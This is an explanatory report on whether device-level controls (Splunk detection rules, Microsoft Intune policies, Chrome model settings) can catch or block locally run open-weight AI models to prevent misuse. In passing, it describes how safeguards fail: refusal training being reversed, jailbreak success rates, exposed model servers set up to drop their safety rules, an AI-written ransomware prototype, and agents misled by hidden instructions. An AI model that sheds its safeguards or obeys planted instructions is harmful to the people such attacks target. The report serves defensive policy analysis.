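# Endpoint controls on running AI model weights as a safeguard against misuse

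## What is an endpoint control on model weights?

An endpoint control on model weights is software or hardware on a device, such as a laptop, that detects, reports or blocks the running of AI models on that device. Companies already use such controls to find out whether staff run AI models that the security team has not approved. It is harder to say whether similar controls could stop people from using freely downloadable models to do harm. The question arises because the usual safeguards against misuse run on the servers of the company that offers the model, which a downloaded model does not use.

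### Weights and the machines that run them

A trained AI model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for a Brussels think tank, uses "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can download, modify and train further. The term is narrower than "open source", because developers of open-weight models often keep back the training data and code, which outsiders would need to rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly matters for misuse, because anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without that data or code.

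Weights come as files, which a program called a runtime must load before the model can run. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, directs users to download the files for its open-weight gpt-oss models from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. It lists Ollama, llama.cpp and vLLM among the compatible runtimes. Local inference means running a model this way on one's own device, so no provider sees the requests or answers.

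Whether a device can run a model depends largely on memory. Developers and hobbyists reduce the memory needed through quantisation, which stores each weight at lower precision, like rounding prices to the nearest pound. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion weights for the larger model, which would fill about 234 gigabytes at 16 bits each. OpenAI stored most of them at 4.25 bits, which cut the total to about 65 gigabytes and let the model fit on a single data-centre graphics chip (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model, with 20.9 billion weights, shrank from about 42 gigabytes to 14 and runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many ordinary laptops have.

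The best open-weight models are too large to fit in that laptop's memory. The Chinese company Moonshot describes its Kimi K3.1 Pro as "3T-class", meaning roughly three trillion weights. Even at 4.25 bits each, those weights would take up about 1.6 terabytes, a hundred times the laptop's memory. So a control on laptops and phones mostly applies to models well below the best open-weight ones.

### One request by two routes

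Suppose someone asks a hosted model, one that a provider runs on its own servers, for help breaking into a company's network. The person first needs an account, which the provider can refuse. The provider can then use a classifier (a program that flags certain kinds of text) to stop the request before the model processes it. If the request gets through, the model may decline to answer, because its developer trained it to decline such requests. If the model does answer, a second classifier can check the answer before the user receives it. The provider can also keep records, look for patterns over weeks of use, and close the account. If someone finds a way around these safeguards, the provider can fix the gap for every user at once or withdraw the model.

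*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), sorts these measures by function. Access safeguards keep dangerous people out of the system. System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour from it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective as attacks change. The developer runs all three types of safeguard.

Endpoint controls can be bypassed. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. On a hosted service, though, the provider can record each attempt and act on those records.

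Now suppose the same person uses a model they downloaded some months ago. They open a runtime and type the same words, and the laptop's own processor computes the answer. There is no account to refuse or close, and no classifier screens the exchange unless the user installs one. Nobody else has a record. Jayachander Reddy Kandakatla, an engineer, points out in a guest post for VentureBeat that all of this works with the Wi-Fi off, and that a company's network monitoring may show no sign of it.

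The only safeguard that comes with downloaded weights is the model's trained tendency to refuse, and it is weak. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the summer of 2026, describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone with access to the weights. The institute's testers found that safeguards barely hindered their work with recent open-weight models. The developer also cannot repair the damage later. OpenAI acknowledged that if attackers retrained its gpt-oss models for harm, it would have no means of adding protections or revoking access. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, the 2026 edition of the international report similarly judged that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when a model is open-weight.

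People have good reasons for wanting models that work like this. AISI lists several, including that data stays with the user, that users can adapt the model to their own tasks, and that no provider can change or discontinue a model they depend on. The provider's absence causes both these benefits and the lack of safeguards. A safeguard on the device that restored oversight would therefore remove some of the benefits people download the models for.

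### Why the question became pressing in 2026

The missing safeguards on open-weight models mattered little while the models were weak. OpenAI relied on this argument when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The company trained the larger model further to make it as dangerous as it could in biology, chemistry and hacking, and found that the result still fell short of its own threshold for high capability. It also noted that existing open models came close to the same biology scores on most tests. These findings apply to one model at one time, and the argument weakens as models improve.

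By the end of 2026, the best open-weight models were months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure. The gap is wider in hacking. AISI put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026.

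A short lag is not new. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind by Raschka's method when it came out in 2024. Epoch AI's average lag for general ability was about three months in October 2025, and it has measured four months since January 2026, so the gap on that index has, if anything, grown slightly. The bigger change is in what closed models can do, which open models then catch up with. In April 2026 AISI tested two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever observed. AISI cautioned that its lag figures do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. But in October Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had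 received the fixes.

Ordinary devices also matter, for two reasons. First, Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the performance of frontier models within a year. Second, some harms don't require a strong model. *Policy Approaches*, a survey of options by the US telecommunications and information agency (NTIA), reports that people use models with well under ten billion weights to make sexual abuse imagery of children and intimate images of adults without their consent.

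The restrictions in the NTIA survey are limits on publishing weights, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, and release in stages. They apply either before the file reaches the user or to access through a provider. They no longer work once a copy is on a private disk, so the device that runs the model is then one of the few remaining places to put a safeguard.

### Endpoints and the people who manage them

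In security, an endpoint is a device that people work on, such as a laptop, desktop computer or phone. A managed device is an endpoint whose settings and software an organisation controls remotely, usually with two kinds of program. Device management software, such as Microsoft Intune, sends out settings, installs and removes programs, and checks whether the device meets the organisation's rules. Endpoint monitoring software, also called endpoint detection and response (EDR), records what happens on the device, such as which programs start and what they connect to, and alerts the security team when something looks wrong.

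Nobody does this for most home computers. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), written for the US standards agency NIST, classes home and small-office machines as "standalone" and says that imposing a list of approved programs on them is generally infeasible, because they have no central management to maintain it. New products are also limited to centrally managed machines. According to AdminDroid, which makes tools for administrators, Microsoft's preview feature for detecting and blocking unapproved AI agents covers only Windows devices enrolled in Intune.

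Controls differ in whether they detect or restrict. A detecting control reports that a model is running but does not stop it. Documentation from Rencore, which makes governance software, describes a list of unapproved local model runners on managed devices, with no action attached to it. Many restricting tools can also run temporarily in audit mode, recording what they would have blocked. Sedgewick and his co-authors recommend starting in this mode, but warn that a tool running in it can log malware but not stop it. Detection is effective only if someone reads the report and has some authority over the user. An employer has that authority, but it is not obvious who would have it over someone using a privately owned computer.

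Restricting controls use one of two kinds of list. Blocklisting stops named programs or files and lets everything else run, as antivirus software does. Allowlisting lets only approved programs run. The plainest example in the NIST guide is a public kiosk that runs only a web browser and its security software. A more familiar example is an office laptop that comes with its programs installed and doesn't let its user add others. The difference matters for AI models because a blocklist of today's popular runtimes lets through a newly published one. An allowlist stops the new runtime, but it also stops every harmless program that nobody has approved yet.

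### Four things a control can act on

The most direct target for an endpoint control is the model file. Software can search a disk for very large files in the usual formats for weights, or it can compute a file's cryptographic hash, a short code derived from its contents, and compare it with a list of hashes. But application allowlisting was developed for programs, and a weights file is data. In their 2015 guide, Sedgewick and his co-authors say that most allowlisting tools can also monitor libraries, scripts and configuration files, but they do not mention weights.

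A control can instead act on the runtime. This is easier because a runtime is an ordinary program, and existing tools can already block programs. But one runtime can load many models, so the control has to block or allow all of them, harmless and dangerous alike.

A third approach is to monitor hardware activity. Generating text keeps a graphics chip or similar processor busy in a way that most office work does not, and Kandakatla advises security teams to watch for repeated heavy use by unapproved programs. This signal does not depend on file names, but it is ambiguous because games and video editing load the same chip. Proposals to build a rule into the chip itself also work at the hardware level.

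Finally, a control can restrict the device's access to company resources instead of blocking the model. If the management software finds that a laptop breaks the rules, the company can block it from email, documents and code repositories until the owner fixes the problem. The model still runs, so the control deters only people who need those resources. The method also depends on accurate information about the device. In its guidance on certain compliance reports, Microsoft tells administrators to treat values that come directly from the device as informational only.

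### Company policy and the prevention of misuse

Discussions of these tools often conflate two largely unrelated aims, protecting the company and preventing misuse of AI models. According to the NIST guide, allowlisting is meant to stop malware, unlicensed programs and other unauthorised software. Kandakatla's reasons for controlling local models are similar. An unvetted model may introduce subtle flaws into the company's code, its licence may forbid commercial use, and some older file formats can carry malicious code that runs when the user loads the model. Kandakatla recognises that running a model on the laptop reduces the risk of leaking confidential data, the usual worry about staff who use AI. Besides monitoring, the post's main remedy is an internal catalogue of approved models that staff can continue to run locally.

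AISI defines a misuse safeguard as a technical measure that prevents users from eliciting harmful information or actions from a model. Under this definition the developer is in charge of the measure, whereas an employer, a device maker or a government would be in charge of an endpoint control. More importantly, preventing misuse is a different aim from enforcing a list of approved software, and the same event can be judged differently under each. An employee who summarises meeting notes with an unapproved model has broken company policy but harmed no one, while one who uses the approved model to write a convincing fraudulent email has broken no rule that such a list can express.

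They also differ in what counts as success. A company that removes unapproved models from 95% of its laptops has done well, because its risk is roughly proportional to the number of laptops that still have them. The same percentage is a poor measure of how well a control prevents serious misuse, which depends on who has the remaining 5%. AISI asks developers to begin any evaluation of a safeguard by stating what it must prevent and which threat actors they have in mind. Companies' endpoint tools address malware and careless or impatient staff, which are different threats from a person who intends harm and can choose which computer to use.

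## Whose misuse could such a control reach?

An endpoint control acts only on the device where it is installed, so how much misuse it could prevent depends first on whose hardware runs the model. An employee or student may use a laptop that an employer or school manages. Malware on a victim's computer may use a model. An attacker may own the computer, rent processors in a data centre, or send requests to a model server that somebody else has left open to the internet. Only the employee or student is at all likely to encounter a control on the machine that runs the model.

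### What current models run on

Whose misuse an endpoint control could reach depends largely on the model's size. The smallest useful models fit on a phone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is on the phone. In *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can* (November 2026), Bartlett reported that a new release of llama.cpp supports a model with two billion weights that handles speech input, speech output and chat. At 4 bits per weight, that model would take up about one gigabyte.

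Many people who run models on their own machines choose slightly larger ones. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a survey of model servers that anyone on the internet can reach, found that the most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights, on 26% of the servers. Of the compressed formats it observed, 72% stored weights at 4 bits. At 4 bits per weight, a model of that size needs roughly four to seven gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop or a gaming graphics card.

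The larger models of 2026 are far too big for a home machine. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has about a trillion weights. The smallest compressed version that Bartlett lists is 233 gigabytes, or under two bits per weight, which is still too big for a home machine with a good graphics card and 64 gigabytes of memory. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives the requirement as a server with eight graphics chips that have more than a terabyte of memory in total.

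Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, needs even more hardware. In *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, the Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026) worked out what it would cost to run. The files take up about 1.4 terabytes. Moonshot recommends at least 64 data-centre chips, which would cost over 17 million yuan (well over $2 million) and draw about 45 kilowatts at full load, much more than a household supply can deliver. A single user willing to wait longer for responses could manage with fewer chips, but would still need far more memory than a personal computer has.

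The models most useful to a hacker run on servers, which an endpoint control on office laptops does not cover. Small models are enough to make intimate images of a classmate, and they also run on home computers, which usually have no such control. As small models improve, more kinds of misuse will become possible on laptops, including privately owned ones.

### Employees and students

A managed laptop is the best case for an endpoint control, because the organisation can install the control and act on what it reports. On such a laptop, the control could block or flag an employee's use of a local model to write fraudulent emails, or a student's use of one to make abusive images. This depends on whether the organisation has turned the control on and how well it detects models.

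Documented cases of serious harm by employees and students using managed devices are hard to find. Public reporting on AI misuse in 2025 and 2026 has mostly been about outside attackers. Employees and students may rarely misuse local models on these devices, or employers and schools may deal with incidents quietly. There is little evidence that the people endpoint controls reach best cause much of the harm.

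Even when an employer manages a laptop, the control applies only to that device. The employee usually also has a private phone, and often a private computer at home, and can use either one for a task that a small model can do.

### Malware on a victim's machine

Malware could be a good target for such a control, because the victim's device may well carry security software. The best-documented example is PromptLock, a piece of ransomware, which is malware that locks or steals files and demands payment. The security company ESET named it and announced it in August 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware. No criminal had used the program, however. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* recounts how ESET learned two days later that it was a research prototype from New York University.

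*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that contains written instructions instead of finished malicious code. A language model writes the code during the attack. The researchers tested the prototype with OpenAI's two gpt-oss models in 30 laboratory runs, ten each on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. On average, the smaller model identified 63% of the planted sensitive files, and the larger one 69%.

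The larger model often refused to read out the contents of those files, so that step succeeded in 10% to 40% of runs, depending on the machine. With the smaller model, it succeeded in 90% or more. An attacker can therefore largely avoid trained refusals by choosing the smaller model.

Raz and colleagues give two reasons for using open-weight models: hosted providers block such requests and suspend the accounts that send them, and anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and repeat the attack without a provider.

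The researchers ran the models on a separate computer with two data-centre graphics chips, and the malware contacted it over a network. The test victims' machines had four to eight gigabytes of memory, too little for even the smaller model. According to The Hacker News (2025), ESET described PromptLock similarly, saying that the malware does not download the model and that an attacker can keep the model on a server elsewhere. A tool that searched the victim's disk for weights would find none.

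Security software on the victim's device could still stop the malware itself. An allowlist could block it without detecting any weights, whether or not the program contacts a language model. The NYU experiments do not show how well this would work, because the researchers assumed that the attacker already had a foothold on the machine and did not study attempts to evade monitoring software.

A control on local models would matter more if malware looked for a model already running on the victim's device, a possibility that Raz and colleagues note but did not test in their experiments. An organisation that removes unapproved runtimes leaves fewer such models to find, although the malware might be able to use an approved runtime just as well.

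Constantin (2026) reported in *NCSC annual review* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI malware to hit British infrastructure by 2028. If that malware follows NYU's laboratory design, defenders will find the malicious program on the victim's device, but the weights will be elsewhere.

### Attackers on their own or rented machines

Attackers were using open-weight models in real intrusions by the autumn of 2026. On November 24 three NCSC officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that they saw attackers pair software that security testers had built for authorised tests with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell illicit access to models that run on a provider's servers.

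The NCSC said Artex was drawing the most attention of any program of this kind. Artex was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Eric Loui, a CrowdStrike analyst, said that such groups find the safeguards on older open models easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an agent with only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

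Neither Martin nor Johnson reports whose hardware ran the models. The attackers may have used their own computers, rented some, or paid a company that hosts open-weight models. The answer makes little difference for endpoint controls, because no employer manages the attacker's computer in any of these cases. An attacker who owns the machine decides what software it runs.

The NCSC recommends defences on the target's side of the attack. Its officials found that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the officials had seen. Fixing those weaknesses makes a company safer wherever the attacker's model runs, whereas a control on the attacker's device could never do so without the attacker's cooperation.

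Nobody knows how much of this activity relies on models that attackers run themselves. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, commenting on Anthropic's reports of misuse, notes that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models. More sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight models to avoid that monitoring, so the reports probably understate what the most capable attackers do. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes open-weight models as giving attackers more options outside monitored services. It also reports that underground markets sell custom models and AI-powered hacking services, so a buyer may not need to run a model.

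Renting a machine is the obvious way to run a very large model without buying the hardware. The renter's laptop then only sends and receives text. It has no weights or model runtime and puts no unusual load on its graphics chip, so a detector that looks for those things will miss the model's use, even on a managed laptop. The renter normally chooses the software on the rented machine. The cloud company can close the account or shut the machine down, but that is a control in the data centre, closer to a model provider's safeguards than to an endpoint control.

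Much ordinary use of open-weight models already goes through companies that host them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a day. That is twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. The figure does not measure misuse, but it shows that an open-weight model need not run on the user's device.

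Attackers may not work from their own machines. Lawfare describes a hacker who used two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. He launched attacks from a computer he had already compromised. Monitoring software on that computer might have detected an intruder, but a search for model weights would not have helped, because both models were closed.

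The longer-term worry is that attackers will need other people's servers less. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that AI companies' guardrails will not work in the long term, partly because smaller open models can run on people's own computers. Most of those computers are not managed by any organisation, so endpoint controls do not reach them.

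### Other people's model servers

Some owners of local models make them available to strangers. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to the internet. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet, to search for exposed Ollama servers. Over 293 days they found 175,108 in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a little over 30% were in China.

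Far fewer servers were available at any one time. The scans picked up 36% of the servers only once. About 13%, or 23,000, appeared more than 100 times and produced nearly 76% of all observations. Censys' *Ollama Drama* counted 21,100 servers on a single day in September 2025, which is close to the number that appeared more than 100 times. About 20,000 is therefore a better estimate than 175,000 of how many servers an attacker could find on a given day.

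Nearly half of the servers advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or contact other systems as well as write text. At least 201 had standard instructions for the model to drop its safety rules. According to SentinelLABS, a stranger could use these machines for free computing while the owner pays for the electricity, and in some cases could send traffic that appears to come from an ordinary household. The scans measured only exposure, so they cannot show how many strangers used the servers or what for.

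An endpoint control on the stranger's device would find no model because the model runs on a server, as with a rented machine. A control on the server could help, largely regardless of the intentions of the person who set it up. For example, if an employee has installed Ollama on a managed office computer and exposed it to the internet by mistake, the employer's software may find and remove it, which would also stop outsiders from misusing it.

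Many of the servers are out of an employer's reach, though. SentinelLABS traced 56% of them to fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. Under a broader grouping, 32% were on the networks of the largest cloud companies and another 32% were on telecom and residential networks. Depending on the method, the researchers could not classify the network for between 16% and 19% of servers. A cloud company can switch off a machine that it rents out, but a security team that finds a server in someone's home may have no authority over it.

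### How reach limits the result

A simple formula shows why the location of the model matters so much:

share of misuse prevented = share on controlled devices × share blocked × (1 − displacement)

Displacement is the share of blocked misuse that moves to a device or service the control does not reach. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that ten of every 100 acts of misuse happen on controlled devices, and the control blocks 60% of those, or six. If displacement is half, three of the six happen anyway on a private phone or a rented server, so the control prevents only three of the 100 acts.

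Now consider only misuse by employees at work, where 90% might happen on controlled devices. With the same detector and the same displacement, the control prevents 27%. Better detection improves both results, but not equally in absolute terms:

| Illustrative assumptions | 10% of misuse on controlled devices | 90% of misuse on controlled devices |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blocks 60%, half moves elsewhere | 3% | 27% |
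| Blocks 100%, half moves elsewhere | 5% | 45% |
| Blocks 100%, none moves elsewhere | 10% | 90% |

The bottom row shows the maximum share of misuse the control could stop. The last two factors in the formula cannot exceed one, so the result cannot exceed the share of misuse that happens on controlled devices. Only wider coverage can raise this limit, however good the detector is. If the share is 10%, even a perfect detector that nobody tries to avoid would not stop the other 90%.

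The 27% is also a share only of misuse by employees at work. If that made up a tenth of all misuse, and the control covered nothing else, the control would prevent 2.7% of all misuse. A government would need this lower figure, though a vendor could truthfully quote the 27%.

The formula's simplifications mostly make the control look more effective than it is. The formula counts every act equally, although one successful attack on a hospital does more harm than many crude phishing emails. The people most likely to do great harm are probably the least likely to use a work laptop, so weighting acts by harm would lower the share that occurs on controlled devices. That share can also fall once people know about the control. Someone who expects to be blocked may use a private computer from the start, and the control will never record an attempt.

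However, the formula can understate the control's benefit because it treats all displaced misuse as a complete failure. A person who gives up on a local model may turn to a hosted one, where a provider's safeguards apply. There is no such benefit if they run the model on a home computer instead.

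## How are local models found and blocked on managed devices today?

Organisations find local models on managed devices mostly by name. Their security software records which programs start, which files appear and which websites the device contacts, and analysts search those records for the names of AI software. Blocking is less developed. Microsoft's newest control, which entered public preview in November 2026, cuts the device off from company resources until the user uninstalls an unapproved program, but it does not stop a model from running.

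### What detection rules search for

Splunk makes software for collecting and searching logs from an organisation's computers, and publishes ready-made searches known as detection rules. Its *Suspicious Local LLM Frameworks* contains three rules for finding large language models (LLMs) on Windows devices, based on logs of running programs, new files and network lookups. The rules work only if the organisation already logs these events, for example with endpoint monitoring software or Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool.

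The broadest rule is Splunk's *Windows Local LLM Framework Execution*, which searches the record of every program that starts on a device. It looks for eleven program names, including Ollama and two similar desktop programs, LM Studio and GPT4All. For some of them, it also checks the name the developer stored inside the program file, which doesn't change when a user renames the file.

Programmers often run models without any of these programs, by writing a short Python script that uses a library to load the weights. The log then shows only that Python started, so the rule also searches command lines, the full text of the instructions that start programs, for words such as "huggingface" and "transformers", the name of a popular library for running models. It also matches any program that one of the listed runtimes has started.

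Splunk's *LLM Model File Creation* rule instead reports new files whose names end in .gguf or .safetensors, two common formats for weights, along with some supporting files. *From Discovery to Defense*, in which Soto explains Splunk's approach, compares GGUF to the MP3 music format because so many programs can use it. The rule can therefore report models for a runtime that is not yet on any list of programs. But it responds only when a file appears, so it misses models that were on the disk before logging began.

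The third signal comes from the network. A program normally looks up a website's numerical address before connecting to it, and Sysmon can record the lookup. Splunk's *Local LLM Framework DNS Query* compares these records with 17 patterns for AI-related sites. Some of the sites, such as Hugging Face, offer models for download. Others belong to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that run models on their own servers, so a match may mean that a program used a hosted model, where the provider's safeguards apply.

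A network lookup is also better evidence of a download than of use, since a downloaded model runs offline. Splunk exempts web browsers from the rule, presumably because every visit to ChatGPT's website would otherwise match. The rule therefore doesn't report models downloaded through a browser, although the file rule should still report those in one of the listed formats.

Soto suggests several more signals, including the folders that runtimes create, the network ports they use to accept requests, and memory use of 8 to 32 gigabytes. Each has innocent explanations, so an analyst would want to see more than one signal before approaching an employee.

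Splunk's reasons for this monitoring are mostly about protecting the company. Soto lists six risks of unapproved AI, and the first five are data leaks, regulatory breaches, unpatched flaws, missing records and unreliable output. Only the sixth, that unmoderated models may give instructions for cyberattacks or other harm, is about misuse.

Elastic's *Connection to Common Large Language Model Endpoints* (2025), a rule from another security company, addresses misuse more directly because it targets malware that queries a language model during an attack. It also searches network lookups, but only those from Windows scripting tools and from programs without a publisher's digital signature, which should spare analysts many false alarms from ordinary AI apps. The rule covers only known AI sites, so it would probably have missed NYU's ransomware prototype, which contacted a model on the researchers'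 own computer.

### False alarms

Some of the false alarms that Splunk warns of come from unrelated programs whose names resemble those of model runtimes. Its examples are "llama-backup" and "janimation", which resemble llama.cpp and Jan. The rule also matches any command line that mentions a folder called "jan", which an accounts department might use for January's invoices. Splunk exempts about fifty ordinary programs, including Word, Excel and the main browsers, which should remove many matches of this kind.

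Most of the other false alarms on Splunk's list involve real models. Developers and data scientists run them with permission, approved laboratories test them, and some office software contains a runtime that the user may not know about. In these cases the rule has correctly found a model, but nobody has broken company policy. Better search terms can't fix this, because the log does not show who has permission. Splunk advises organisations to record which people and departments may run models and to filter them out. The filter comes empty, so each organisation has to fill it in and keep it up to date.

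Splunk also ships all three rules switched off. If an organisation turns them on, they run every hour but do not raise alerts or block anything. Splunk classes them as "hunting" detections, meant for analysts who are already looking for something.

### Microsoft's inventory of agents

Microsoft has a stronger position than Splunk because it makes Windows and sells the software that many companies use to manage it. In May 2026 it put Agent 365, a service for overseeing AI agents, on general sale (Microsoft, 2026). Agents are programs in which a model takes actions, such as editing files, as well as writing text. At the same time, Microsoft announced previews of features that find unapproved agents through Intune and through Defender, its endpoint monitoring software.

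These features detect agents rather than local models. Microsoft uses "local AI agent" to mean a program on the device, but the model behind it often runs on a provider's server. Microsoft's June 2026 list of supported agents had 23 entries. They included ChatGPT Desktop and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, which normally use hosted models. The only model runtime on the list was Ollama Desktop. LM Studio and llama.cpp, which Splunk's rules cover, were missing. The list has probably grown since then, judging by the title of Nair (2026), *Manage And Monitor 40 Local AI Agents In Microsoft 365 Admin Centre*.

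Discovery starts automatically if an organisation has the right licence and its Windows devices already use Defender. Analysts can see which agent is on which device and who uses it. They can also trace which company resources that user's account can open, to help decide which cases to examine first. But Microsoft says in the same preview documentation that the feature is only for discovery and investigation. It raises no alerts, so someone has to check the results, as with Splunk's rules.

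### How a restricted app costs a device its access

Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (November 17, 2026) explains how a company can act on what it finds, such as an AI app it doesn't want on its laptops.

The administrator first has to switch on Intune's app inventory, because devices don't report to it by default. According to Microsoft, the inventory draws on the registry entries that Windows uses to uninstall programs and on Windows' record of apps from the Microsoft Store. It covers only Windows 10 and 11 devices that the company has enrolled in Intune and joined to Entra, Microsoft's system for managing user accounts. Active devices report several times a day.

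The administrator then finds the app's identifier in the inventory, enters it as restricted software in a Microsoft software compliance policy, and chooses which groups of devices or users the policy applies to. The policy alone labels a device as non-compliant but doesn't block anything, so the company also needs a rule in a feature called Conditional Access that lets only compliant devices open company resources.

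With both in place, Intune marks any targeted device that has the app as non-compliant, and Conditional Access blocks the device from protected resources. The block applies to everything the user does on that device, even when the app isn't running. The company can write a message that tells the user what is wrong and how to fix it. After uninstalling the app, the user can ask for an immediate check, and access returns if the device meets the company's other requirements.

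KBY Technologies' *Intune Software Compliance Policy for AI Agents*, a trade summary from December 5, points out that a single restricted app can therefore cut someone off from email, files and the Teams chat service. An employee who installed an AI app out of curiosity would suddenly lose access. The summary recommends a small trial first, with Conditional Access in report-only mode where possible. In this mode, a form of audit mode, the logs record who would have lost access.

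The policy can act only on apps that the inventory lists. Microsoft says that administrators using the preview cannot select editor extensions (add-ons for a programmer's text editor), npm packages (software that developers install through a JavaScript tool), or standalone executables (programs that run without an installer). Some agents also work inside several apps, each of which may need its own entry. KBY Technologies concludes that the policy works well for desktop apps but poorly for command-line tools.

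This gap matters for local models because skilled users often work from the command line. Soto describes llama.cpp as a command-line engine mainly for such users. So the policy is likely to work best on beginners who install a desktop chat app, and they are probably not the people whose misuse would be most serious.

The inventory doesn't cover weights, so a device becomes compliant again when the user removes the restricted app, even if the model files are still on the disk. This is enough for a company that wants to get rid of an insecure app, but it is a weak safeguard against misuse because a person who keeps the weights needs only another runtime to use them.

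Microsoft's *Local AI Agent Baseline*, also in preview, is a set of Intune settings meant to block OpenClaw, an agent that some employees run without permission. OpenClaw depends on Node.js, a widely used program for running JavaScript, and the baseline's two firewall rules stop Node.js from connecting to the internet. Microsoft warns that the settings may not fully block agents and may also block other software; many harmless programs use Node.js. Such rules can disable an agent whose model is on a provider's server, but they would not stop a model that runs on the laptop itself.

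### Limiting what an approved agent can do

Many companies want their staff to use agents, and Microsoft offers them a way to contain those agents. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) was generally available on Windows 11 by October 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026). Developers who support MXC run each of their agent's tasks inside a container, a boundary that Windows enforces and the agent cannot change while it works.

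On managed devices, the administrator uses Intune to limit what any container may allow. Microsoft describes settings for network access and for folders, which can be off limits, read-only or open to changes. For example, a company might let a programming agent work in one project's folder but keep it out of the folder that holds passwords. When an agent requests a container, Windows grants the request if it is within the administrator's limits. Otherwise, Windows refuses it and gives the agent enough information to try a narrower request.

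The policy initially covers two programming agents, GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and applies only to agents whose developers have adopted MXC. In its announcement the same day, Microsoft said the policies were still rolling out and that it was extending them to more situations.

Containing an agent limits which files and networks it can reach, but not what the model writes. An agent confined to one project folder could still draft a convincing fraudulent email about that project, and the user could copy the text out and send it. Blocking the model would prevent it from drafting the email, at least on that device.

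On the other hand, containment can prevent some harm that a block on local models would miss. An agent task without external network access cannot attack another company's computers, whether its model runs on the laptop or on a provider's server. This would help if an approved agent made a mistake or followed malicious instructions hidden in a document. It is less useful against a user who intends harm, who can choose an agent that doesn't support MXC. To guard against such a user, an organisation would also need a way to keep other agents off the device.

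On phones, Intune can protect work data inside AI apps that support it. For example, administrators can restrict copying and pasting or require a PIN. Microsoft says this works whether or not the phone is enrolled, which makes it one of the few controls here that can cover an employee's private device. But it governs only how supported apps handle work data, so the employee can still run any other model on the same phone.

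### Models inside browsers and operating systems

Some local models arrive on a device without the user choosing them. Google's Chrome browser downloads a small model called Gemini Nano for features that run on the device. *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, by the security company TrendAI, gives the model's size as 4.27 gigabytes and reports that Chrome installs it on qualifying desktop computers without asking. Any website with an encrypted connection can then run the model when the user visits, without asking for consent and with no limit on how often. The download annoyed some users when they noticed it in the spring of 2026. According to Android Authority, Chrome needs about 20 gigabytes of free space to download the model, and users can turn off the features in the browser's settings.

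Splunk's three rules would probably not report this model. The program and network rules exempt Chrome, and the file rule doesn't cover the name of the main model file, weights.bin. So a company that relied on these rules might conclude that it had almost no local models even if most of its laptops had one.

Administrators can turn the model off for every user with the Chrome policy GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings. Chrome downloads the model by default or if the policy is set to 0, and a value of 1 prevents the download. A security checklist for Chrome on Windows that STIG Viewer (2025) reproduces requires the value 1. HTMD Blog's guide *Disable Automatic Download of GenAI Mode in Google Chrome with an Intune* explains how companies that use Intune can send out the setting from its standard catalogue without writing a script.

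The policy also works on devices that already have the model. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* says the browser deletes the model if a company policy disables the feature. Microsoft Edge has a policy of the same name, and Windows Report's *You Can Now Block Automatic AI Model Downloads in Edge and Chrome* adds that a change takes effect without a browser restart.

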